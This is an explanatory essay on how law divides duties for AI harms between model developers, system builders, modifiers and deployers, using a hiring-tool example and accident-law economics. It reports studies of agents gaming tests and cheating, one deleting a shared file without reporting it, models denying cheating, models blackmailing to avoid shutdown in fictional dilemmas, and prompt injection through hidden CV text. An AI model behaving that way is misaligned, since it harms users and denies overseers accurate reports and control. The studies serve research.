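# How the law divides duties between AI model developers and the businesses that deploy their models

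## How an AI product passes from model developer to deployer

Most AI products pass through several companies before they reach the people they affect. One company trains a model, another turns it into a product, and a third uses the product in its own work. If the product harms someone, the cause may be the trained model, a later change to it, or the way a business used the product. The law then has to settle which company should have taken precautions and which pays for the harm.

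Three bodies of law apply here. Colorado's current statute, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), regulates automated systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act sets rules for AI systems and the models inside them, and takes effect in stages that run into 2028. Product liability law, in Europe and the United States, lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from the companies that made or supplied it.

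Rules of this kind determine who compensates the victim and how much reason companies have to prevent the harm. The test of each rule is therefore whether the party best able to correct a model's behaviour has enough reason to do so.

### A hiring tool and the companies behind it

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can use to build many products. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that screens job applicants. An employer subscribes to the tool and relies on it when choosing whom to interview. The laboratory is the model developer, the software firm is the system builder, and the employer is the deployer.

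The laboratory chooses the training data and trains the model, producing a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. It can change those weights through further training or replace one version of the model with another. The laboratory knows what went into the model and how it performed in the laboratory's own tests, but usually knows much less about what happens afterwards. The software firm uses the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the firm's program send text to the laboratory's computers and receive an answer. Depending on the contract, the laboratory may be able to inspect that traffic, but it does not learn whom the employer hired.

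The software firm decides what the model receives and how its answers are used. It might send each CV with the job description and an instruction to rate the match, then turn the ratings into a ranked list. It can rewrite the instruction, strip names and dates of birth from the CVs, change the ranking formula or move to a different laboratory's model. It can also test the tool, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. It cannot inspect the training data, and can alter the weights only if the laboratory sells that as a service.

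The employer writes the job criteria, sets the minimum score for an interview, and decides whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications. It is the only company of the three that knows who applied and what happened to them, but it sees little of the tool itself beyond the scores. If older applicants repeatedly score near the bottom, the employer has the records that would reveal the pattern, the software firm could find it by testing, and the laboratory may never hear of it. Which company could fix the problem depends on where in the chain it arose.

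Information therefore has to travel in both directions along the supply chain. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) points out that businesses at the end of the chain need to know how a system was developed to meet their own legal responsibilities. They also need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. Brown adds that some companies selling directly to customers, perhaps small ones, lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk themselves. Few companies have the capital to train a leading model, so a small software firm is likely to be one of a developer's many customers, with little say over what the developer tells it or fixes.

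### Merged roles, extra parties and public weights

The three-company chain is only one arrangement. Brown distinguishes systems that an organisation builds in-house, systems that depend on another company's API, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a particular customer. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's past job advertisements and the CVs it judged suitable. Chains can also branch. In one of Brown's examples, the developer of a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer bought a voice recognition model from another company to transcribe doctors' comments. A hospital using that tool depends on models from two companies.

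Sometimes one company fills several roles. If a laboratory sells its own screening tool, complaints about the tool reach people who can retrain the model. A large employer that builds a tool for its own recruiters on a laboratory's model controls the instructions and ranking formula as well as the cut-off score, but it has no software firm to blame or sue.

Another company, the modifier, may stand between the laboratory and the software firm. It fine-tunes or otherwise alters a model someone else trained. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose systems as frequently adapted to particular fields. Adaptation makes the cause of a problem harder to find. If the tool treats older applicants badly, the cause may be the original training, the examples the modifier used, or a combination of the two.

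When a laboratory publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the software firm can run a copy on its own computers and fine-tune it without asking the laboratory. This gives the firm more control over the model than it has through an API. The laboratory can no longer see how people use the model, and may not know that the screening tool exists. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

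### What the laws call each company

The statutory terms "developer" in Colorado and "provider" in Europe often refer to a company other than the one that trained the model. The European Union's product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), add the older terms "manufacturer" and "component".

| Company in the hiring example | Colorado General Assembly, 2026 Act | EU AI Act | European Union, product liability directive |
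|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Developer in some cases | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Probably manufacturer of a component |
| Software firm | Developer | Provider of an AI system | Manufacturer |
| Employer that buys the tool | Deployer | Deployer | None, as a mere user |
| Employer that builds the tool for itself | Deployer only | Provider and deployer | Manufacturer |

Under the Colorado General Assembly's 2026 Act, developers include anyone doing business in the state who develops or sells a "covered" tool, most obviously software firms. A tool is covered if it materially influences a "consequential decision", meaning a decision on access to, or the terms of, things such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance or health care. Anyone who modifies a system is also a developer if they deliberately change its use so that it becomes a covered tool.

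Whether the laboratory counts as a developer depends on what it intended and what it knew. The definition includes a company that develops a component "designed, marketed, intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted" for use in a covered tool, but excludes one that had no actual knowledge that its component was used in such a tool. So a laboratory is very likely a developer if it signed a contract with the software firm to supply a model for recruitment, but probably not if its customer opened an ordinary account and never mentioned hiring. Another exception releases an earlier developer when an unaffiliated company modifies the system in a way that changes its intended use, which may help a laboratory whose model someone else has adapted for hiring.

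These boundaries may still change. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reports that the Colorado attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026 that would extend obligations to "midstream developers". The term seems to refer to companies in the middle of the chain, like the software firm or a modifier. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that the office also sought views, ahead of a hearing on 26 October, on how to divide responsibilities when a deployer relies on an outside vendor's tool.

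The EU AI Act deliberately defines "provider" to cover more than one company in the chain. Under *Article 3*, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name. *Recital 97* treats the model and the system as separate legal notions, so the laboratory is the provider of the model and the software firm is the provider of the screening system. A laboratory that sells its own screening tool is the provider of both. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the model provider and the system provider can be different companies, and that obligations may apply at both levels.

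A company can also become a provider without building anything. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, which activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces, a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the provider's obligations. The Act lists employment as a high-risk use, so an employer that relabels the software firm's tool as its own becomes its provider. It is not yet clear how this works in borderline cases. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted. Mondaq reports that the date for high-risk rules on employment tools has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which leaves time to finish the guidelines.

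Colorado and the EU classify an employer that builds its own AI tool differently. Colorado does not treat the employer as a developer as long as it does not make the system available to anyone else for consequential decisions. The EU's AI Act counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service, so the employer is a provider and owes a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. Under its preamble, the providers of AI systems under the AI Act should count as manufacturers, which plainly includes the software firm. That passage does not mention model providers, but a component may be any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone integrates into a product or connects to it, and a model inside a screening tool fits that description well. The supplier of a free model may be exempt.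 If someone supplies free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects, but the original maker cannot. It is less certain that a commercial laboratory publishing its weights would qualify for this exemption.

### Duties before harm and liability after it

The law can impose duties on businesses in such a chain that a regulator can enforce before anyone is harmed, or it can make someone liable to the victim afterwards. Colorado's attorney general could take action against the software firm for withholding documents that the 2026 Act requires, even if no applicant had yet lost an interview as a result. A discrimination lawsuit requires an applicant who has lost an interview that way.

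Regulation and liability each have a practical weakness. A regulator can act early, but it can enforce only the duties that someone thought to write down, and it needs staff to check them. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the new Act, assuming the department would need the equivalent of 0.4 of an extra employee. Liability doesn't depend on inspectors and can cover failures that no legislator foresaw, but a victim has to suspect what happened and prove it. This is hard for a rejected applicant, who generally sees only the rejection.

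Under the European Union's directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the victim shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, though the defendant may rebut the presumption. In Colorado, complying with the 2026 Act is not a defence to a claim under another law.

A duty of care is a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, such as testing the screening tool for age bias before selling it. Colorado's earlier statute, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), placed this duty on both developers and deployers, requiring "reasonable care" against known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. The governor signed its replacement, the 2026 Act, on 14 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026).

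A disclosure duty requires a company only to pass on information, not to improve the product. For example, if the software firm knows that the tool is unreliable for translated CVs, it must tell the employer.

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. If defective software in a heating system burns a tenant, the manufacturer pays even if it tested the software carefully. The European directive imposes strict liability, but discrimination by itself does not trigger it, so the rejected applicant would have to rely on some other law.

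The remaining terms describe how companies split the damages. In a hypothetical case, an applicant wins $100,000, and the court assigns 50% of the fault to the laboratory, 30% to the software firm and 20% to the employer.

Under joint and several liability, the applicant may collect the whole $100,000 from any one of them, including the employer. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the employer pays $20,000 and the applicant must pursue the others for the rest. The difference matters most when a company cannot pay. If the software firm is bankrupt, several liability leaves the applicant $30,000 short, whereas under joint and several liability the companies that can still pay must cover that loss.

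Recourse is the right of a party that has paid the victim to recover some or all of that money from another responsible party. An employer that has paid the full $100,000 could seek $50,000 from the laboratory and $30,000 from the software firm. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses. If the software firm had promised in the subscription contract to cover everything the employer might owe, and the promise was enforceable, the employer could also recover the $20,000 for its own one-fifth share of the fault and would end up paying nothing.

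## Which party can fix which kind of model behaviour

Correcting a model's behaviour requires four separate abilities: noticing a failure, tracing its cause, changing the behaviour and stopping the model's use. Some companies in a supply chain have more of these abilities than others. For example, an employer may be the first to notice that its screening tool marks down older applicants, and it can cancel its subscription the same day, but it may be unable to find the cause or fix it.

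### The four powers and who holds them

A laboratory can test a model for failures before release, but Bengio and colleagues report that such testing has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. After release, users see failures that the laboratory missed. One public collection, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* from Reward Hacking in the Wild, holds 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a file editor. The reports are unverified. A language model sorted them by type and rated 121 as severe.

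Users readily notice when an agent deletes a file, but they are less likely to notice that it broke a rule while producing a plausible result. Asking the agent is not a reliable way to find out. Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

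Records of an agent's steps are more useful. UK AISI used a language model to read each agent's full reasoning and actions and flag breaches of the rules. The institute treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a similar automated judge highly effective at detecting clear-cut cheating on programming problems. A company that keeps such records can therefore find many hidden failures with little labour. For the hiring tool, that company is usually the software firm.

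To trace a cause, a company has to change one thing at a time. The software firm can submit the same CVs with a different instruction, or send the same CVs and instruction to another laboratory's model. If the pattern disappears with the other model, the original model is at least part of the cause. A company that has modified a model can run the same tests on the original and on its own version. Neither company can find out which part of the original training caused the pattern, because that may require retraining the model on different data. The employer can compare applicants' scores by age, but it cannot see how the tool produced them.

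A developer can correct a model's weights, and the correction can reach every customer that uses its API. A business that deploys the model can give it better instructions, but these improve only that business's product. If a thousand firms build on a flawed model, each has to find its own workaround.

Each party can act to stop the use of a model without understanding what caused its behaviour. The employer can stop relying on the tool, the software firm can withdraw it from all its subscribers, and the laboratory can remove the model from its API, though nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.

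### Where failures come from

Failures of the hiring tool could arise at any of these points, and the cheapest remedy varies with the origin.

| Origin of the failure | Example | Cheapest remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model rates long careers poorly under any instruction | Retrain the model once for all customers | Laboratory |
| Later modification | Fine-tuning on past hiring decisions teaches the model to prefer young applicants | Correct the examples and fine-tune again | Modifier |
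| The deployer's instructions | The job criteria ask for a "digital native" | Rewrite the criteria | Employer |
| Data and tools | An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to award full marks | Remove hidden text before the model reads the CV | Software firm |
| A combination | A slight bias in the model and a high cut-off score together exclude most older applicants | Lower the cut-off now and retrain later | Employer, then laboratory |

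If an employer has unusual job criteria, editing a sentence in its instructions to the model is far cheaper than having the developer retrain it. But when a flaw affects thousands of products, the developer is probably what liability theorists call the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

### How much depends on training

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It lets readers compare many models on the same kind of failure. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that passes for success without doing the job properly. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far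 Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All the models faced the same scenarios, so most of this gap must come from the models themselves. Models from the same developer also differ. Faisal reports 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently reduce cheating a good deal from one model to another.

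The ranking cannot show which training choice made the difference, because the models also differ in size and ability. The estimates are also rough, with a confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. This makes the order of the leading models uncertain but hardly affects the gap between the top and bottom models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes the items harder for outsiders to check. It pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

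Experiments that alter the training give more direct evidence. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes how Anthropic used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on many tasks that the model could pass by cheating. Anthropic chose tasks known to have this weakness to approximate a training run without its usual precautions. The model learned to cheat, and Faisal reports that the habit carried over into more serious misbehaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, accordingly tells developers that they must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such unintended solutions, but businesses further down the chain cannot redesign those tasks.

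A developer can also correct a failure badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier finding that models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, considered three explanations for this behaviour in the Claude 4 models: training had accidentally rewarded it, it had spread from training meant to improve the model's abilities, or the safety training had left a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible, since nearly all the safety examples were ordinary conversations, while in the dilemmas the model was acting on its own with tools.

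The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test. This cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But training on dilemmas so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

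Examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice worked better, although they looked quite unlike the test. Training on about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) of this material gave as good a test result as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The resulting model also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour in the automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19%.

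These results come from older Claude models in invented situations, and Anthropic both trained the models and designed the tests. They are still relevant to how far a customer can rely on a supplier's fix. If the software firm reports a failure and the laboratory trains the model on similar cases, the firm's own test may then pass while related failures remain. The laboratory is better placed to find those failures if it runs separate audits.

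Earlier stages of training can also influence behaviour in ways that are hard to see from the final stage alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical final training in good conduct. The models could still end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on earlier. A modifier that knows only the final stage therefore lacks some of the information it needs to predict how the model will respond to further training.

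### What modifiers can break, and what they can check

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the modifier has a harmless purpose and uses harmless examples. Qi and colleagues found this in 2023 with commonly used datasets, both for downloadable models and for models available through an API. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in three models that take sound as input, using four harmless datasets and two safety tests. Attempts to obtain a harmful answer succeeded less than 10% of the time before fine-tuning and up to 87.12% of the time afterwards. The higher figure is a worst case, because the researchers filtered the recordings instead of choosing them at random, but a modifier could assemble a similar set without knowing it.

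*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small part of the weights, so further training easily disturbs it. The paper proposes a way to score training examples by how much they degrade safety, which might let a modifier discard the worst ones before training. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a fine-tuned model may refuse fewer harmful requests even though a simple statistical test on its internal activity can still identify them. A modifier with the weights could in principle use that signal to build a filter, but one working through an API normally cannot see the internal activity.

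This difference in access is central to the argument of *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). The paper covers anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise alters another company's model, including by building software around it that changes what it can do. This definition includes many system builders as well as modifiers, but excludes a business that uses a model as it stands.

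Williams and colleagues note that rules on laboratories can fail if someone later undoes the laboratory's precautions. The laboratory cannot foresee or prevent every harmful change because it has too many customers, and they are too varied. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify the models, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. The businesses making the changes may be no better able to judge them, because they often know little about how the laboratory trained the model. They may weaken a safeguard without knowing it, and with only API access they may be unable to repair it. A business that holds the model's weights may be better able to find and correct such problems.

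The argument does not rule out holding either side responsible for a bad modification. A modifier that cannot explain why its model has become less safe can still detect the change by running the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, which only requires sending text and reading the answers. The laboratory can supply such a test or restrict which changes its API permits, without predicting each customer's project. Restrictions have limits, however. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions while evading the checks on their training data.

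Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both developers and downstream businesses. Where governments regulate laboratories, they recommend requiring the laboratories to reduce the risks from later modification. They would extend duties to downstream businesses only where those businesses can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. One reason for caution is that they found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing concrete harm, perhaps because causation is so hard to prove. The EU already treats some modifiers as providers of a new model, depending on the size of the change.

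### How much depends on deployment

A model can behave very differently once a business deploys it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, each with a design registered in advance, with 20,111 agents and six leading commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that merely returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault.

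When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights had not changed, and the rule against cheating was still in force.

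The teammate's example does not account for the whole rise in cheating from 7%, because the team instructions also contributed. They included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence but no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a team condition without the sentence. Whoever wrote the instructions could have quickly removed that part of the problem by deleting the sentence.

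Better checking did not stop the cheating from spreading. When Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared file also cheated, although nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". A warning from an honest teammate worked well before the system had accepted the cheat, but much less well afterwards. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and asks whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would stop the spread. The business that runs the agents can take both measures without access to the model's weights.

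Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. No one knows how often such a cascade starts in ordinary business use. Most of the experiments also used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The high rate of copying therefore came from both a susceptible model and a workplace that rewarded the wrong result, and correcting either might have prevented it.

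Instructions alone are a weaker remedy than changing the setup in which a model works. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the web for published solutions. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some warnings than without them. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test equipment. A system builder can prevent most of the cheating by adding a few sentences to the instructions, but would need to cut off web access or protect the equipment to deal with the rest.

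Failures that come through data and tools often involve an outsider. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an agent will read, as when a job applicant hides text in a CV. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 leading models in a competition, and that every model was vulnerable to some of them. Since the laboratories have not eliminated this weakness, a system builder has to limit the damage. An attacker has much less to gain from a screening tool that can only return a score than from one that can also send emails or open personnel files.

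Responsibility is harder to divide when a business removes a safeguard and the model then behaves badly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a case at the UK institute in which an agent took hacking actions in the real world. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and not told the models to stay offline. They were still unsure whether or when the agent understood that its actions were real. Closing the network connection would have been the simplest way to prevent the incident, but only the developer could make the model more careful in the next open environment.

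### Whether a deployer can simply choose another model

A deployer dissatisfied with one model can use another, so it may not need any of the laboratory's powers. The Gray Swan results give some support to this objection. A firm that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra could expect much less cheating on similar tasks, without knowing how either company trained its model. It might not have to change supplier, since Google's Gemini 4 models also did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

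Many deployers, though, don't choose the model they use. An employer that subscribes to a screening tool gets whichever model the software firm picked and may not know which one it is. The employer can switch vendors, but the new tool may use the same model.

A software firm that can choose between models needs to know which one suits its purpose. Most safety data still come from developers, as Faisal notes, and independent rankings vary by hazard. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, while OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for resisting reward hacking. A firm that switched models to reduce cheating could therefore become more vulnerable to instructions planted in doctored CVs. Rankings may also vary by setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which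 an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A low rate of cheating on office tasks is also no evidence that a model treats older applicants fairly.

Some failures are common to nearly all the available models. All five models in the UK tests cheated, as did 21 of the 22 that Kouremetis tested without a warning. Switching models can reduce such a failure but is unlikely to remove it. Switching also costs money, because the firm has to adapt its instructions and repeat its tests, and any fine-tuning it paid for does not carry over to the new model.

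Switching to a model without the flaw protects only the business that switches and its customers. Everyone else who uses the old model is still exposed to the flaw until the developer retrains it, and losing one small customer gives the developer little reason to do so.

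## When bearing the cost of harm makes a party act

Retraining a model to prevent harm costs the developer money, while the harm itself falls on job applicants, borrowers or patients the developer never deals with. Liability can give the developer a financial reason to act by making it pay for some of that harm. A precaution is then worth taking, for the developer, if it costs less than the liability it is expected to prevent.

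### The condition for taking a precaution

A company that considers only its own costs takes a precaution when:

cost of the precaution < harm avoided × company's share of the loss × chance of having to pay

A company's incentive is adequate if it would take every precaution that costs less than the harm it avoids. The harm avoided is the amount by which the precaution reduces expected harm, which is the probability of an accident times the damage it would do. The company's share of the cost of harm is what it finally pays, after any recourse or indemnity. Its chance of having to pay depends on whether a victim notices the harm, traces it to the company and proves the claim.

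This condition follows from the standard economic analysis of accidents, which *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out. Suppose a company spends x on care, and an accident causing harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. A company that pays for all the harm it causes faces the same total, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. If it pays for only half the harm, or escapes liability half the time, its own expected cost is x + ½p(x)h, and it spends less on care.

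Suppose a flaw in a model causes $10,000 of expected harm at each of 100 deployers, or $1 million in all. The developer can halve the harm by retraining the model for $200,000, or each deployer can halve the harm in its own business by installing an $8,000 filter.

A filter costs $8,000 and avoids $5,000 of harm, so no deployer will buy one, even if it is certain to bear the whole loss. Filters would also be a net loss to society, because 100 of them would cost $800,000 and avoid only $500,000 of harm. Retraining avoids the same $500,000 for $200,000, but the developer will retrain only if it expects to bear more than 40% of the loss, since 40% of $500,000 is $200,000.

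That 40% is the developer's share of the loss multiplied by its chance of having to pay. If courts assign the developer half the loss, it acts only if it thinks its chance of having to pay is above 80%. If only one victim in ten wins a claim, the developer will not act even if the law makes it liable for the whole loss.

If the law puts the whole loss on the deployers, they gain as a group by paying for the retraining, which would cost each of them $2,000 and save each $5,000. But each gains more if the other 99 pay, and 100 businesses that may not know of one another are unlikely to organise a collection.

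The threshold depends on the precaution's cost relative to the harm it prevents. For a $50,000 fix with the same effect, a company would need to expect to bear only 10% of the loss. For a $450,000 fix, which is still worth making, it would need to expect to bear 90%. Dividing a loss among several companies therefore does little to discourage cheap precautions, such as rewriting an instruction, but it can stop companies from taking expensive ones that would benefit society overall.

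The company also has to be able to pay. A software firm with $100,000 in assets has as much to lose from a $100,000 judgment as from a $10 million one, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

### The cheapest cost avoider, and accidents that two parties can prevent

In the example, the developer is clearly the company to hold liable. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi based a theory of accident law on such comparisons in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. He argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, which often means placing a loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply.

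Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this idea into a test for courts. Under an older test, from the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected harm, so the court has to estimate both figures. Hirschoff and Calabresi would have the court decide only which party was in the better position to compare the costs and act on the result. That party pays for accidents and compares the costs itself. This approach is attractive for AI because a judge would not have to work out how much safety training a model should have had.

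Shavell points out that the idea of a single cheapest cost avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, with one all-or-nothing precaution. But many AI failures have more than one cause. Suppose the filter in the example costs $1,000 instead of $8,000, and halves whatever harm remains after any retraining.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
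|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Retraining only | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Filters only | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 |

A court looking for a single cheapest cost avoider would choose the deployers, and the total cost would be $600,000. Using both precautions would cost less, but dividing the loss equally does not lead the parties to use both. Each deployer installs a filter, because spending $1,000 on it saves the deployer at least $1,250 in expected payments. With the filters in place, retraining would avoid only another $250,000 of harm. The developer's half of that is $125,000, which is less than the $200,000 cost of retraining, so the developer does not retrain the model.

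*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) and Shavell's later survey examine accidents that both the injurer and the victim can help prevent, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Under a negligence rule, the driver pays for the whole loss if he took less than due care; otherwise, the pedestrian bears it. The driver therefore takes due care to avoid liability, and the pedestrian, expecting this, also takes care because he will bear the loss from any accident that still happens.

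The same logic can apply to two companies that may both owe compensation to someone else. Here the developer is in the driver's position, the deployers are in the pedestrian's, and the applicant collects from whichever of them is liable. A developer that fails to retrain would pay for at least $500,000 of harm, so it spends $200,000 on retraining. The deployers then pay for the remaining harm, so each spends $1,000 to avoid paying $2,500. The developer and the deployers therefore both take precautions, at the lowest total cost.

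This result depends on the court knowing what due care was. The court must estimate how each party's care affects the risk, and it cannot set a standard for behaviour it cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror (Shavell's example). A developer's choice of training tasks may be just as hard to assess. Under a negligence rule, the developer can neglect precautions the court cannot observe without being held liable, whereas under strict liability it must pay for the resulting harm.

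Another solution is to make the payments add up to more than the loss. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) includes such rules in its analysis of accidents with several defendants. If the developer and the deployers each had to pay the full loss, perhaps one to the victims and the other to the state, both precautions in the example would be worth taking. Ordinary compensation law cannot do this, because the defendants' shares have to add up to 100% of the loss.

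Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Shavell's work to AI supply chains. They conclude that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them bearing none of the loss encourages that party to invest too little in preventing it. The example supports the stronger conclusion that a party may invest too little even when it bears part of the loss, since the developer there bears half and still does too little.

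### When prices and reputation reward the fix

A developer might also retrain the model because its customers will pay more for a safer one. Shavell uses the example of food poisoning at restaurants to show that this depends on what customers know. If diners know the risk at each restaurant, they avoid the dangerous ones, and restaurants take proper care even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, because nobody can tell that it is safer. Restaurants then take too little care unless the law makes them liable.

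A deployer that is liable for its model's failures is in the diner's position. In the original example, it would pay up to $5,000 more for the retrained model, and the developer needs only $2,000 from each of the 100 deployers to cover its costs. The developer could therefore profit from retraining the model without being liable itself.

This works only if deployers can tell that the retrained model is safer. Public tests such as Gray Swan's help them judge the hazards tested, but many deployers, like Shavell's less informed diners, know little about the other hazards. Reputation has a similar limit. A developer may lose business over an agent that deletes files, but is unlikely to lose it over a bias that no one has detected.

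The deployers must also bear the loss in the first place. If rejected applicants never sue, a safer model saves an employer nothing, so the employer will not pay extra for it. The price of a model can pass liability up the supply chain only if some company in the chain is already liable.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A regulator can also require a minimum level of safety directly, and the effect depends on which company has to meet it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between a developer and a specialist. The specialist adapts the developer's model for a particular use, as a system builder or modifier would. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and play runs as follows:

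1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree on δ, the developer's share of the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
4. The specialist raises safety to its final level β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns revenue of rβ₁, which the companies divide as agreed.

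Either company can withdraw, and then both earn nothing. Otherwise their payoffs are:

- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

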